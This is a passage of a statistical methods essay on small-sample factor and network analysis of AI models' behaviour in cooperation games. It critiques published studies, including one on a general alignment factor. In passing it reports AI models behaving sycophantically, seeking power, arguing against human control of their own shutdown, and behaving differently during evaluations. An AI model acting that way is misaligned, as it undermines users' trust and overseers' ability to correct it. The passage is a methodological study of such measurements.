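Priors can also help choose the number of factors. One approach starts with more factors than the study could need and pulls the loadings of each additional factor more strongly toward zero, so that superfluous factors have almost no effect. Another gives each number of factors a prior probability and updates it with the data. The likelihood ratio test in the ten-game example indicates how far thirty AI models can move that probability. With communalities of 0.5, the test is non-significant in about 95 per cent of samples if there is one factor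 and in about 60 per cent if there are two that correlate at 0.7. After a non-significant result, a researcher who began with even odds should therefore put the probability of one factor at 0.95/(0.95 + 0.60), or 61 per cent. With communalities of 0.25, the figure is 51 per cent. If the prior probability had been 80 per cent, the results would be 86 and 81 per cent. A full Bayesian analysis uses more of the data than this, but a study that reports an 80 per cent probability of one factor should also report the prior probability.

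### Default priors

Many programs supply priors automatically. Smid, McNeish and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Versus Frequentist Estimation for Structural Equation Models in Small Sample Contexts*, reviewed the simulation evidence and concluded that wide default priors, which users often assume have little influence on the estimates, can cause severe bias in small samples, often worse than that of maximum likelihood and similar methods. McNeish (2016), in *On Using Bayesian Methods to Address Small Sample Problems*, had already warned that small-sample estimates are highly sensitive to the prior.

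According to *Dangers of the Defaults* (2020), the default prior for a factor loading in Mplus 8.4 is normal with a standard deviation of 100,000. If a game's unique variance is 1, this prior gives a probability of about 99.998 per cent that the game's communality is above 0.9. A large sample would outweigh the prior, but by the paper's standard, two units per unknown parameter is a very small sample. Thirty AI models playing ten games provide only one unit per parameter in a one-factor model, which has ten loadings, ten unique variances and ten average scores to estimate.

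Zitzmann, Lüdtke and colleagues (2021) replied to Smid and colleagues in *On the performance of Bayesian approaches in small samples*. They argue that bias is the wrong thing to focus on when samples are small, because a slightly biased estimate that varies little can be closer to the truth than an unbiased one that varies a lot. They also present a Bayesian method with a smaller mean squared error than maximum likelihood. The results in the last table support their argument for factors that correlate at 0.5 or less.

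But that argument applies to a single study. Suppose ten independent studies, each of 30 units, estimate a true factor correlation of 0.7. Averaging their estimates reduces the variance but not the bias. Based on the figures from Lüdtke and colleagues, the average of ten posterior means would typically be off by 0.20, and the average of ten posterior modes by 0.10. Estimates with little bias are therefore more useful when the results of several small studies will be combined.

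Both sides agree that the choice of prior needs care. One way to examine a prior is a prior predictive check, in which the researcher draws loadings and unique variances from the prior, simulates tables of scores, and checks whether they look plausible. The Mplus default would fail because it produces cooperation rates in the tens of thousands. The check can also expose assumptions in priors that look harmless. For example, a uniform prior between 0 and 1 on each of ten loadings treats every size in that range as equally likely. But it also gives every pair of games an expected correlation of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which builds a general factor into the model before it is fitted to any data.

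The researcher can repeat the analysis with other reasonable priors, as in the table of correlations above. This sensitivity analysis is more useful if the researcher lists the priors before seeing the data. *Dangers of the Defaults* also advises looking for posteriors much wider or narrower than expected from the prior and the data together. It warns against using the same data to set the prior and to update it. Splitting the sample would avoid this but leave 15 AI models in each half.

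*Bayesian estimation with informative priors is indistinguishable from data falsification* (2019) makes a much harsher criticism. It argues that only informative priors add anything, because uniform priors give nearly the same results as conventional methods. In the worked example, a prior centered on 0.40 has the same effect as inventing eleven AI models that confirm the hypothesis, which shows why someone might object. But the comparison with falsification goes too far, because readers can inspect a published prior and redo the calculation if they disagree with it. Uniform priors also don't always reproduce conventional results in small factor models, where the posterior mean was 0.57 and the maximum likelihood estimate 0.70.

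### Could human data supply the prior?

Human studies are the obvious source for an informative prior, because they used the same games with thousands of people. Reigstad and colleagues found correlations of 0.05 to 0.31, which would suggest a prior centered on about 0.15. AI models may show a similar pattern, since language models learn from human writing, including writing about fairness, trust and these games.

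People differ in temperament and upbringing, while AI models differ in capability, in the companies that train them and in the rules those companies set. Any of these differences between models could change their behavior in all the games or only a few. Even if the average person in the training text were perfectly consistent, we could not infer from that how AI models differ from one another.

Measurement error also complicates the choice of prior. Most of the human correlations come from single choices, whereas an AI model's cooperation rate can be an average over hundreds of runs. If each human choice had a reliability of 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.20 would correspond to 0.40 between error-free scores. The same human data could therefore justify a prior centered on 0.20 or on 0.40. In the example with 20 AI models, the interval would include zero with the prior centered on 0.20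 but exclude it with the prior centered on 0.40.

Human data can probably support a general expectation, such as that correlations between different cooperation games are more likely to be positive than negative and seldom above 0.8. They don't justify the narrow prior in the table, which has a center of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.1. That prior has as much weight as data from 100 AI models, and it reduced an observed correlation of 0.40 to 0.19. A human-based prior would be most convincing if its results were reported next to those from a prior centered on zero, so that readers could see whether the conclusion depends on it.

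### Problems that remain

All these methods treat the AI models in the sample as independent. A Bayesian program weights the data according to N, so if 25 related models carry as much information as 11 independent ones, it gives the data too much weight and the prior too little. The automatic choice of $\delta$ and the BIC also overcount the data, so both lead to too little shrinkage.

Regularization and priors can't correct for a common cause that the model omits. If capability makes every pair of games correlate at 0.49, shrinkage with $\delta = 0.3$ lowers all the correlations to 0.34, and the general factor is weaker but still capability. A prior that favors positive loadings would strengthen that factor.

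When two models predict the same correlations, as the correlated-factors and higher-order models do with three kinds of games, the data can't distinguish between them. A Bayesian program may still report that one is more probable, because the two models' priors assign different probabilities to the possible loadings.

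## Network models as an alternative to factors

In a factor model, scores on different games correlate because they share a common cause. But behaviors could also affect each other directly. An AI model that learns in training to split money equally might carry that habit over to trust games, and from there to public goods games, without having any general disposition to cooperate. Network models represent correlations as direct links between games. Each game is a node, and an edge joins two games whose scores remain correlated after controlling for the other games.

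### Partial correlations

The usual network model for continuous scores is the Gaussian graphical model. Its edges are partial correlations, and each one is the correlation that remains between two games after the analysis holds all the others constant. For three games, the partial correlation between the first two is

$$r_{12\cdot 3} = \frac{r_{12} - r_{13}r_{23}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{13}^2)(1-r_{23}^2)}}$$

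If games 1 and 2 correlate only because both are related to game 3, then $r_{12} = r_{13}r_{23}$, the partial correlation is zero, and the network has no edge between them. For more games, Epskamp and Fried (2016), in *A Tutorial on Regularized Partial Correlation Networks*, give a general formula. It uses the inverse of the covariance matrix, $K = \Sigma^{-1}$, whose entries are $\kappa_{ij}$:

$$r_{ij\cdot\text{rest}} = -\frac{\kappa_{ij}}{\sqrt{\kappa_{ii}\kappa_{jj}}}$$

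Suppose three games each load 0.7 on one factor, so every pair correlates at 0.49. The partial correlation between any two games, holding the third constant, is (0.49 − 0.49²)/(1 − 0.49²) = 0.33, so the network has an edge between every pair. Holding a game constant would remove everything the other two share only if that game had a loading of 1, and these games measure the factor imperfectly.

The same is true of any number of games. With unique variances $\theta_j^2$, inverting the one-factor covariance matrix gives

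$$\kappa_{ij} = -\frac{\lambda_i\lambda_j}{\theta_i^2\theta_j^2\left(1+\sum_m \lambda_m^2/\theta_m^2\right)}$$

This is zero only if one of the two loadings is zero. A general factor therefore implies a fully connected network. However, the edges become weaker as the number of games grows:

| Loading of every game | Correlation | Partial correlation, 3 games | 10 games | 38 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
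| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.025 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.026 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.027 |

Extra games help a factor analysis because they all contribute to estimating the same factor. In a network, they spread the shared variance over more edges, so each edge is harder to detect. With three games and 30 AI models, the 95 per cent interval around a partial correlation of 0.33 runs from −0.04 to 0.62. With ten games and the same 30 models, a partial correlation must reach about 0.42 to be distinguishable from zero, but its true value is only 0.10 if all loadings are 0.7. A study would need about 400 AI models to have a 50 per cent chance of detecting an edge that weak. With 38 games and 25 AI models, the covariance matrix has no inverse, so the formula for partial correlations cannot be used.

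If one factor explains the correlations and all loadings are positive, no true partial correlation can be negative. Epskamp and Fried therefore regard unexpected negative edges as particularly interesting. But with 30 AI models and ten games that each load 0.7 on the factor, about a third of the estimated partial correlations would be negative by chance. Negative edges can also appear if a researcher selects units by their total score, for example by studying only the most cooperative AI models.

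### The graphical lasso

Estimated partial correlations are almost never exactly zero, so a network without any penalty connects every pair of games. The graphical lasso removes weak edges by penalizing the entries of $K$. It maximizes

$$\ln|K| - \mathrm{tr}(SK) - \tau\sum_{i<j}|\kappa_{ij}|$$

where $S$ is the sample correlation matrix and $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty. The usual procedure has four steps:

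1. Compute the correlations between the games.
2. Choose about 100 penalties, from one strong enough to remove every edge down to one a hundredth as strong.
3. Estimate a network with each penalty.
4. Calculate the extended Bayesian information criterion (EBIC) for each network and keep the network with the lowest value.

The criterion is

$$\text{EBIC} = -2L + E\ln N + 4\gamma E\ln p$$

where $L$ is the log-likelihood and $E$ is the number of edges. The last term is what distinguishes it from the ordinary BIC. The researcher sets $\gamma$, usually between 0 and 0.5, and higher values favor networks with fewer edges.

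For ten games, 30 AI models and $\gamma = 0.5$, each edge adds 3.4 + 4.6 = 8.0 to the EBIC. A fully connected network has 45 edges, which add 360, so its EBIC is lower than the empty network's only if it lowers $-2L$ by more than 360. The next table gives the average reduction in $-2L$ when one factor explains all the correlations and the network is fitted without a penalty.

| Loading of every game | Reduction in −2L, N = 30 | N at which the full network beats the empty one |
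|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97 | about 300 |
| 0.7 | 186 | about 80 |
| 0.8 | 273 | about 45 |
| 0.9 | 440 | about 23 |

With 30 AI models and loadings of 0.8 or less, the EBIC ranks an empty network above the true one, in which every game is connected. A network with only a few edges could still score better than both, but the lasso makes this difficult because it shrinks strong relations along with weak ones. Suppose two games correlate at 0.60 and neither is related to any other game. An edge between them adds 8.0 to the EBIC, and it improves the fit by at least that much only if the lasso shrinks the correlation by no more than about 0.33. A lasso penalty that mild also keeps many weaker edges that don't improve the fit enough. At this sample size, the procedure will therefore tend to return few edges or none unless the loadings are very high.

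Epskamp and Fried show the effect of sample size with data on 20 symptoms of post-traumatic stress. With 221 people and $\gamma = 0.5$, the network had 87 of 190 possible edges. With only 50 of those people, it had none. The symptoms were still related, so an empty network is not evidence that the variables are unrelated. The lasso is designed to avoid false edges, and it can leave out an edge either because the relation is absent or because the data are too noisy to show it. Epskamp and Fried compare this to a non-significant test, which does not show that the null hypothesis is true.

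Lowering $\gamma$ to 0 makes edges more likely to appear, but more of them are false. In a simulation with 100 people and eight variables connected in a chain, a $\gamma$ of 0.25 or 0.5 recovered the true network, while a $\gamma$ of 0 added three weak false edges. A chain is an easy case because most of its possible edges are absent. Epskamp and Fried note that the method typically misses more edges when the true network is dense, and a general factor produces the densest network possible.

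The number of edges also depends on N, so researchers shouldn't compare the density of a network from 25 AI models with that of a network from several hundred people. The network from the AI models could be sparser just because the sample is smaller.

### Exploratory graph analysis

Several factors appear in a network as clusters. In the earlier example with ten games and two factors, games correlate at 0.50 within a factor and at 0.35 between factors. The corresponding partial correlations are 0.18 and 0.03, a much sharper contrast. *Exploratory graph analysis* (Golino and Epskamp, 2017) introduced a method that uses this contrast to find the number of factors.

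Exploratory graph analysis (EGA) estimates a network with the graphical lasso and then looks for clusters, usually with the Walktrap algorithm. Walktrap uses random walks that move from game to game, following strong edges more often than weak ones. It starts with every game in its own cluster and merges clusters from which walks tend to reach the same games. The researcher interprets each final cluster as a dimension.

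Walktrap usually chooses the final division by its modularity, the share of edge weight inside clusters minus the share expected by chance. For a single cluster, both shares are 100%, so its modularity is always zero. In a perfectly even network of ten games, zero is still the highest score, since splitting the games into two groups of five gives −0.06. But in a small sample, some edges will be stronger than others by chance, and a split that keeps the strongly connected games together can easily score above zero. Cosemans, Rosseel and Gelper (2021), in *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention*, explain that the original algorithm is therefore not expected to work well when there is one factor. In 2020, Golino and colleagues published a remedy that adds four simulated variables with loadings of 0.70 on their own factor. One real factor then appears as one cluster next to the simulated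 one.

Golino and Epskamp compared EGA with parallel analysis on simulated two-valued items, using samples of 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000. They did not vary the loadings. The table gives the percentage of samples in which each method found the correct number of factors at the smallest sample size, 100.

| Factors | Items per factor | Correlation between factors | Parallel analysis | EGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
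| 2 | 5 | 0 | 95 | 92 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 83 | 85 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.7 | 64 | 67 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.5 | 98 | 86 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.7 | 90 | 58 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 97 | 68 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.5 | 18 | 50 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.5 | 93 | 97 |

EGA did better mainly when there were four correlated factors with few items each. With two factors and at least 500 units, both methods were correct in 98 per cent or more of samples, even when the factors correlated at 0.7.

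Parallel analysis's 64 per cent looks much better than its result in the calculation for ten games, where it needed about 300 units to find the second factor half the time. Golino and Epskamp used a version based on factor analysis instead of principal components, which probably explains much of the difference. Their simulation had no one-factor condition, so it did not measure how often either method splits a single factor. In the two-factor samples of 100, EGA overestimated the number of factors by 0.30 on average and parallel analysis by 0.03.

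The 2020 study included data with one factor and varied the loadings. *Estimating the Stability of Psychological Dimensions via Bootstrap Exploratory Graph Analysis* (Christensen and Golino, 2021) reports that EGA found one factor in 96 per cent of the one-factor samples, and parallel analysis with principal components did so in all of them. Across all conditions, EGA was right 88 per cent of the time, and the two versions of parallel analysis were right 82 and 83 per cent of the time. In a later simulation with loadings between 0.40 and 0.70, EGA with Walktrap and parallel analysis with principal components were both right 88 per cent of the time.

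Brandenburg (2022), in *Validierung und Weiterentwicklung neuer Methoden zur Bestimmung der Faktorenzahl in explorativen Faktorenanalysen*, found EGA about as accurate as parallel analysis when each variable reflected one factor, but considerably less accurate when each reflected two. EGA may therefore be a poor choice for the structure that many researchers expect, in which a trust game, for example, measures both general cooperation and something specific to trust. Cosemans and colleagues, however, added minor influences to their simulated data and still found EGA more accurate than the traditional methods in most conditions.

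None of these results shows how EGA performs with 30 AI models. Christensen and Golino explain that EGA starts with $\gamma = 0.5$ and lowers $\gamma$ in steps toward 0 as long as any variable has no edges. With 30 AI models, $\gamma$ would probably often end at 0, and the clusters would then come from the setting that lets in the most false edges.

### Bootstrap stability

To measure how stable the clusters are, Christensen and Golino repeat EGA on several hundred new samples, drawn either from the original units with replacement or from a normal distribution with the observed correlations. They then count how often each number of clusters appears. Structural consistency is the proportion of samples in which a cluster reappears with exactly the same items, and item stability is the proportion in which an item is assigned to its original cluster.

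Even a moderately large sample can give unstable results. *Cross-cultural adaptation and validation of the Conjoint Community Resiliency Assessment Measure (CCRAM)* applied the method to 27 items and 384 people. The original analysis found three clusters, but only 64 per cent of the bootstrap samples did. Christensen and Golino's own simulations used at least 250 units.

With 30 AI models, instability would be a useful warning, but stability would be weaker evidence. Both kinds of bootstrap sample start from the observed correlations, so a strong cluster that arose by chance in the original 30 models will tend to reappear. Redrawing 30 models with replacement also leaves only about 19 distinct models in each sample, and the rest are exact duplicates.

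### Why fit cannot settle the cause

Network and factor models can be equivalent, so Epskamp and Fried reject a network's good fit as proof that games affect one another directly. In the example with three games, one factor with loadings of 0.7 and a network with three edges of 0.33 imply the same correlations. Testing more AI models would give more precise estimates of those correlations but could not show which process produced them.

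Conversely, a fully connected network can generate data that fit a general factor model, a result Golino and Epskamp credit to van der Maas and colleagues. *Network Psychometrics* (2016) extends the argument to binary variables and stresses that nothing in such a network corresponds to a factor with causal power.

Some networks are easier to tell apart from a factor. Suppose a dictator game and a public goods game each correlate at 0.5 with a trust game, and at 0.25 with each other. A network can fit these correlations without an edge between the dictator and public goods games. A single factor fits them only if the trust game has a loading of 1, which makes the factor identical to the trust game. Epskamp and Fried add that equivalent models can differ in plausibility, since some simple networks would require many factors to reproduce.

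Epskamp, Rhemtulla and Borsboom (2016), in *Generalized Network Psychometrics*, describe a framework for fitting and comparing factor models, network models and combinations of the two. One combination has a common factor plus direct links between the parts of particular game scores that the factor doesn't explain. This could suit a study in which all games share a cooperative factor but two of them also involve dividing money. However, each link adds a parameter to estimate from the same few AI models.

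### Training on one game and testing the others

Experiments can distinguish between explanations that fit the same correlations. VanderWeele (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation*, points out that treating a factor as a real cause is a strong assumption, because it means that anything that changes the indicators must do so through the factor. VanderWeele develops a test that can reject this assumption even though the factor is not observed.

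For AI models, a researcher could train a copy of one model to cooperate in a single game, then compare the copy with the original in the other games. Under the one-factor equation, training that raises the model's standing on the factor by $d$ raises its score in game $j$ by $\lambda_j d$. Suppose the loadings are 0.8 for the public goods game, 0.6 for the dictator game and 0.5 for the trust game. If training on the dictator game raises the factor by half a standard deviation, public goods contributions should rise by 0.40 standard deviations and trust by 0.25. The changes in the untrained games should be proportional to their loadings, whichever game the researcher trains on.

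If the games are instead linked directly, with the dictator game linked to the trust game and the trust game to the public goods game, training on the dictator game should change trust more than public goods contributions. Which games show the largest changes would depend on which game researchers trained the model on, so they should train separate copies on several games. Even this would not distinguish every network from a factor, because a network with equally strong links between all games predicts much the same changes as a factor with equal loadings.

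If only the trained game changed, the result would be harder to interpret, because training may have altered only that game's unique part. That would leave open whether a common factor exists. A change in every game could also be misleading if the copy has merely learned to choose the first option. The researcher can guard against this by varying the order and names of the options, and by training another copy to defect.

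Such an experiment needs fewer AI models than a factor analysis because it compares each copy with its own original and can reduce measurement error with repeated runs. But it would only show how the effects of training spread within the models it uses. Differences between existing AI models could still have another cause, such as company policies that target each kind of game separately.

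## Published factor analyses of small samples of AI models

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) summarizes two factor analyses of AI models' ability scores, with samples of very different sizes. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) analyzed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) analyzed 591 language models, selected from 3,862, and found a general factor that explained 66 per cent of the variance.

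### Ability scores in small and large samples

By the usual standards, the three-factor model of Burnell and colleagues fitted badly, with a CFI of 0.70 and an RMSEA of 0.26. Some of the poor fit comes from the small sample. For 27 tasks, three factors and 29 AI models, Bartlett's multiplier is 1 − 71/168 = 0.58. Even an exactly true three-factor model with free loadings would then have an expected RMSEA of about 0.16, and probably slightly more, because the multiplier corrects too little when there are almost as many tasks as AI models. The reported 0.26 is higher, so the three factors may leave out something real. Burnell and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian version as a check, but it used the same 29 AI models.

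Three factors and one general factor can both describe the same data, so the larger study did not necessarily correct the smaller one. Suppose each of the 27 tasks measures one of three abilities, with nine tasks per ability and communalities of 0.7, and the abilities correlate at 0.7. Tasks then correlate at 0.70 within an ability and at 0.49 across abilities. The first eigenvalue is 1 + 8 × 0.70 + 18 × 0.49 = 15.4, or 57 per cent of the variance, so one researcher could report a strong general factor where another reports three factors.

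The choice of AI models matters too. Two tests that each load 0.7 on an ability correlate at 0.49. If a researcher adds very weak and very strong models until the standard deviation of the ability doubles, each test's shared variance grows from 0.49 to 1.96 while its unique variance stays at 0.51, and the correlation rises to 1.96/2.47 = 0.79. The number of tests matters less. If all tests correlate at 0.6, the first component accounts for 68 per cent of the variance with five tests and 61 per cent with 27.

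A third data set suggests that the number of models may matter little. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) is a study of cooperation, but it also lists the scores of 41 open-weight AI models (those whose weights anyone can download) on four ability benchmarks. These cover general knowledge, instruction following, difficult science questions and mathematics. The correlations calculated from these scores range from 0.30, between instruction following and science, to 0.87, between general knowledge and science. The first component accounts for 66 per cent of the variance, the same share that Ilić and Gignac reported for 591 models.

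The exact match is a coincidence, because a principal component of only four tests overstates the common factor and one model can shift the result. On the instruction-following test, which Kumar and colleagues ran themselves, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 30.1 and the next-lowest model scored 54.5. Without gpt-oss-20b, the first component's share of the variance rises to 71 per cent.

### A general alignment factor

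Petrova and Burden applied the same methods to alignment, meaning how well AI models behave when a user or a situation pushes them to behave badly. They tested 24 AI models from nine companies on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviors, including sycophancy, privacy and power seeking. In one scenario, a user asks for help pitching a business that loses $90 on every customer, then cites past fundraising and a famous startup program to get the model to drop its objections. Another AI system, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each conversation from 1 to 5.

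A PCA of the 37 behaviors gave a first eigenvalue of 22.28, or 60.2 per cent of the variance. About 95 per cent of the correlations were positive, and the average correlation was 0.54. In the parallel analysis, the 95th percentile of the largest eigenvalue from random data was 5.34. This is about what random matrix theory predicts, a value slightly above the Marchenko-Pastur edge of 5.03 for 37 indicators and 24 AI models. The observed first eigenvalue is about four times the 5.34 threshold, so chance is not a plausible explanation for it.

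It is less clear that there is only one dimension. The second component explains 7.8 per cent of the variance, an eigenvalue of 2.9. That is well below 5.34, but parallel analysis tends to miss a second factor behind a strong first one. The first component accounts for 22.3 of the total variance of 37, leaving 14.7 for the other 36 components. The empirical Kaiser criterion therefore puts the second threshold at 14.7/36 × 5.03 = 2.1, which the second component exceeds. This threshold may be too low, because the published loadings imply that some behaviors have far more unique variance than others, which widens the range of chance eigenvalues. A rough calculation that allows for this gives a threshold of about 2.6, which the second component still narrowly exceeds.

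Petrova and Burden also cite a Cronbach's alpha of 0.978. Alpha estimates how closely the total score would agree with the total from another set of similar indicators. For standardized scores it depends only on the number of indicators $p$ and their average correlation $\bar r$:

$$\alpha = \frac{p\,\bar r}{1+(p-1)\,\bar r}$$

With 37 indicators and an average correlation of 0.54, alpha is 0.98. But suppose 18 of the behaviors measured one trait and 19 measured an unrelated one, with correlations of 0.6 within each group and none between the groups. The average correlation would be 0.29, and alpha would still be 0.94. A high alpha shows that the total score is reliable. With 37 indicators, even an average correlation of 0.10 gives an alpha of 0.80.

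Petrova and Burden argue that the parallel analysis, the 60.2 per cent, the alpha and the mostly positive correlations converge on a robust structure. All four summarize the same correlation matrix, so they would all be misleading if something other than alignment had raised the correlations. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that they have fewer models (24) than behaviors (37), that this rules out the standard tests of sampling adequacy, and that the factor structure may not be stable.

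### What else could raise the correlations

The company is one candidate, because models from the same company tend to have similar overall scores. Anthropic's three models score between 4.33 and 4.66, and Mistral's three between 2.92 and 3.16. Across all 24 models, differences between companies account for 85 per cent of the variance in the overall score, and the intraclass correlation is about 0.78. If every behavior had an intraclass correlation that high, the 24 models would carry about as much information as 10 independent ones. The chance edge would then rise to about 8.5, still far below the observed 22.28. The factor therefore remains well above chance after this correction, but it mostly describes differences between companies.

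This matters for the paper's suggestion that training on one alignment behavior may transfer to others. A company that invests heavily in honesty training probably also invests in privacy and safety. The scores would then correlate even if each kind of training affected only its own target. Petrova and Burden mention this possibility among the paper's limitations.

The judge is another possible explanation. Since one AI system scored all 37 behaviors, any general preference it has for a model's style, such as long and careful answers, affects every column of the table. Psychologists call this a halo effect. If the behaviors themselves were unrelated but the judge's preference accounted for 30 per cent of the variance in each score, every pair of scores would correlate at 0.30. The first eigenvalue would then be 1 + 36 × 0.30 = 11.8, more than twice the random threshold.

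Petrova and Burden checked the judge against two other AI models and human raters. On about 450 transcripts, its scores correlated at 0.72 with Gemini 3 Pro's and 0.77 with GPT-5.2's. On 50 transcripts, they correlated at 0.84 with the human raters' average scores. All three AI judges rated Claude models 0.34 to 0.39 points higher than other models, which is good evidence that the Claude judge did not favor its own family. A judge that was merely stricter than another would not distort the results either, because standardizing the columns removes differences in severity.

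But a preference that all the judges share would pass these checks. One result in the paper hints at such a problem. The judge and the human raters also marked which of the listed good and bad behaviors each conversation contained. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.69 for the good behaviors and 0.11 for the bad ones. They often reached the same verdict for different reasons, which would be expected if an overall impression drove some of the scores. A study could test this by giving different behaviors to different judges. A preference unique to one judge would then raise only the correlations among the behaviors that judge had scored. Cooperation rates in games avoid the problem because a program can calculate them without a judge.

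Capability is the third candidate. Among the 19 AI models with a published score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, the alignment factor correlated with the index at 0.72. The paper concludes that capability explains about 52 per cent of the variance in alignment. But with only 19 models, the 95 per cent interval for the correlation runs from 0.40 to 0.88, which corresponds to an explained share of 16 to 78 per cent.

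If each behavior relates to capability only through the factor, a sizable factor would remain after controlling for capability. A typical behavior, with a loading of about 0.73, would correlate with capability at 0.73 × 0.72 = 0.53, so the average partial correlation between two behaviors would be (0.54 − 0.28)/(1 − 0.28) = 0.36. This estimate is uncertain because the 0.72 is uncertain.

### The behavior with a negative loading

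Thirty-six of the 37 loadings were positive, and the other, self-preservation, was −0.113. Petrova and Burden infer that models with high alignment show less self-preserving behavior, and suggest a fundamental tension between pursuing goals persistently and accepting shutdown.

With 24 AI models, the interval around a loading of −0.113 runs from about −0.49 to 0.30, so the sample is too small to show whether the loading differs from zero. Even the strongest negative correlation, −0.26 with resistance to harmful system prompts, is not distinguishable from zero.

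The sign of the loading also appears to have the opposite meaning. In the scoring guide, a model that supports keeping its own kill switch gets a 5 and one that argues against human control gets a 1, so a high self-preservation score means little self-preservation. Unless Petrova and Burden reversed the scores before the analysis, a negative loading would mean the better-aligned models were slightly less willing to accept shutdown.

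A simpler explanation for some of the low positive loadings is that the models' scores varied too little to correlate strongly with other measures. Appropriate behavior during evaluations loaded only 0.37, but all 24 models scored between 4.40 and 5.00 on it. A game in which nearly every AI model cooperates would have a low loading for the same reason, even if it is a good test of cooperation in less cooperative models.

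### Thirty-eight games and two components

The alignment study measured how AI models treat users, and only one of its 37 behaviors concerns coordination with other agents. Affonso comes closer to testing for a general cooperative factor, with 25 AI models and 38 games. The first component explains 24.8 per cent of the variance and the second 10.1 per cent.

Whether these figures are larger than chance depends on the number of indicators. The PCA used up to five measures per game, which makes at most 190 indicators, but the paper does not state how many entered the analysis. Dividing the Marchenko-Pastur edge by $p$ gives the share of variance at which chance components end:

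$$\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{p}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\right)^2$$

For 190 indicators and 25 AI models, this is 7.4 per cent, and the 95th percentile for the largest chance component is about 8 per cent. The table applies the formula to three of the data sets. Its last column uses the effective sample size that would result if half the variance in every score lay between companies.

| Data | AI models | Indicators | First component | Chance edge, independent models | Chance edge, related models |
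|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores listed by Kumar and colleagues | 41 | 4 | 66% | 43% | 59% |
| Alignment scores, Petrova and Burden | 24 | 37 | 60% | 14% | 18% |
| Game measures, Affonso | 25 | up to 190 | 25% | 7% | 14% |

Affonso's first component exceeds both edges. The second, at 10.1 per cent, exceeds only the edge for independent models. It would not exceed that edge either if the analysis used fewer than about 70 indicators. The five measures of each game also overlap, which raises the edge further. If three of the five were perfectly correlated within each game and the games had nothing in common, chance components would reach nearly 10 per cent.

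Even if the first component exceeds chance, it may not measure cooperation. The five measures are entropy (how evenly a model spreads its choices over the options), consistency, first-round rate, endgame shift and dominant rate, which is presumably the share of the most frequent choice. The cooperation rate itself is not among them. A model that cooperates in 98 per cent of rounds has the same entropy and dominant rate as one that defects in 98 per cent. Affonso describes the first component as "overall behavioural intensity", and a model could score high on it by mostly cooperating or mostly defecting. The figure's caption nonetheless links the two components to "prosociality and strategic competence", although it describes the second as separating games by their strategic structure.

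### Different opponents for different models

A new analysis could use the cooperation rates instead, but the nine frontier models played only fixed strategies, so their rates are hard to compare with those of the 16 cheaper models. Cooperation averaged 55 per cent in the frontier group and 30 per cent in the cheaper group, and this difference accounts for 36 per cent of the variance among the 25 models. If the difference were equally large in every game, the grouping alone would produce correlations of about 0.36 between games.

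Some of the gap may reflect what frontier models are like, but some comes from their opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 92.8 per cent of rounds after its opponent had cooperated and in 4.5 per cent after its opponent had defected. For Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the cheaper models, the figures were 68.5 and 5.1 per cent. Opus's opponents had cooperated in 72 per cent of the preceding rounds, and Haiku's in only 50 per cent. If Opus's opponents had cooperated as often as Haiku's, Opus would have cooperated in about 49 per cent of these rounds instead of 68, and its lead over Haiku would have shrunk from 32 points to 12. This adjustment overcorrects somewhat, because opponents such as tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, cooperate more with a model that cooperates. Still, a researcher should compare all 25 models only on games against the same fixed strategies.

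The number of trials also differs. Opus 4.6 has 72 trials across the ten cooperation games, about seven per game, and Haiku 4.5 has 528. With seven trials, a frontier model's rate in a single game has a standard error of roughly 13 percentage points, compared with about 5 for Haiku. Chance variation would therefore weaken the correlations among games more for the frontier models than for the cheaper ones.

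Several of the ten cooperation games are also very similar. Four are prisoner's dilemmas that differ only in their payoffs, and three are public goods games that differ only in how much a contribution returns. A factor on which these seven games load could reflect little more than how each model habitually plays two games.

### Do different kinds of cooperation go together?

Affonso's supplementary tables allow two small checks on this question. The first compares the two conditional rates just described. A generally cooperative model should cooperate more than other models both after an opponent cooperates and after one defects. Across the 25 models, the two rates correlate at −0.18, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.53 to 0.24. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always cooperates after an opponent cooperates and almost never does after a defection, while DeepSeek R1 cooperates after 51 per cent of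 its opponents' cooperative moves and 23 per cent of their defections. So even within the cooperation games, there is no sign that reciprocating and forgiving belong to one trait.

The models also differed in when they cooperated, which overall cooperation rates don't show. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 cooperated in 56 and 54 per cent of rounds, but in the tenth and last round, when the opponent could no longer retaliate, their rates were 0 and 1.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time in that round.

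The second check compares different games. Affonso reports that trust follows a pattern parallel to cooperation, and gives average scores on both for each of the seven companies. These averages correlate at only 0.09. The correlation is low because of Meta, whose only model, Llama 3.3 70B, has the highest trust score of any company and the lowest cooperation rate. Without Meta, the correlation is 0.79. Neither correlation is distinguishable from zero, and the result depends too heavily on one AI model to show whether trust and cooperation go together across companies.

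Affonso's bargaining results do not establish that cooperation and tough negotiating are unrelated, though the paper calls them "orthogonal". The share of the total that a model demanded when playing other models lay between 0.32 and 0.51 regardless of its cooperation rate. But the paper gives no correlation coefficient, and the models that cooperated about 70 per cent of the time never played other models, so the comparison cannot show whether they demand less.

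However, the same paper also reports a pattern that a general cooperative factor would produce. Anthropic's models asked for only 32 to 41 per cent in the Nash demand game, in which two players each claim a share and get nothing if the claims add up to more than the total. OpenAI's newest models demanded more and also cooperated less. A difference between the two companies could equally explain this pattern.

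### Six cooperation games and 41 open-weight models

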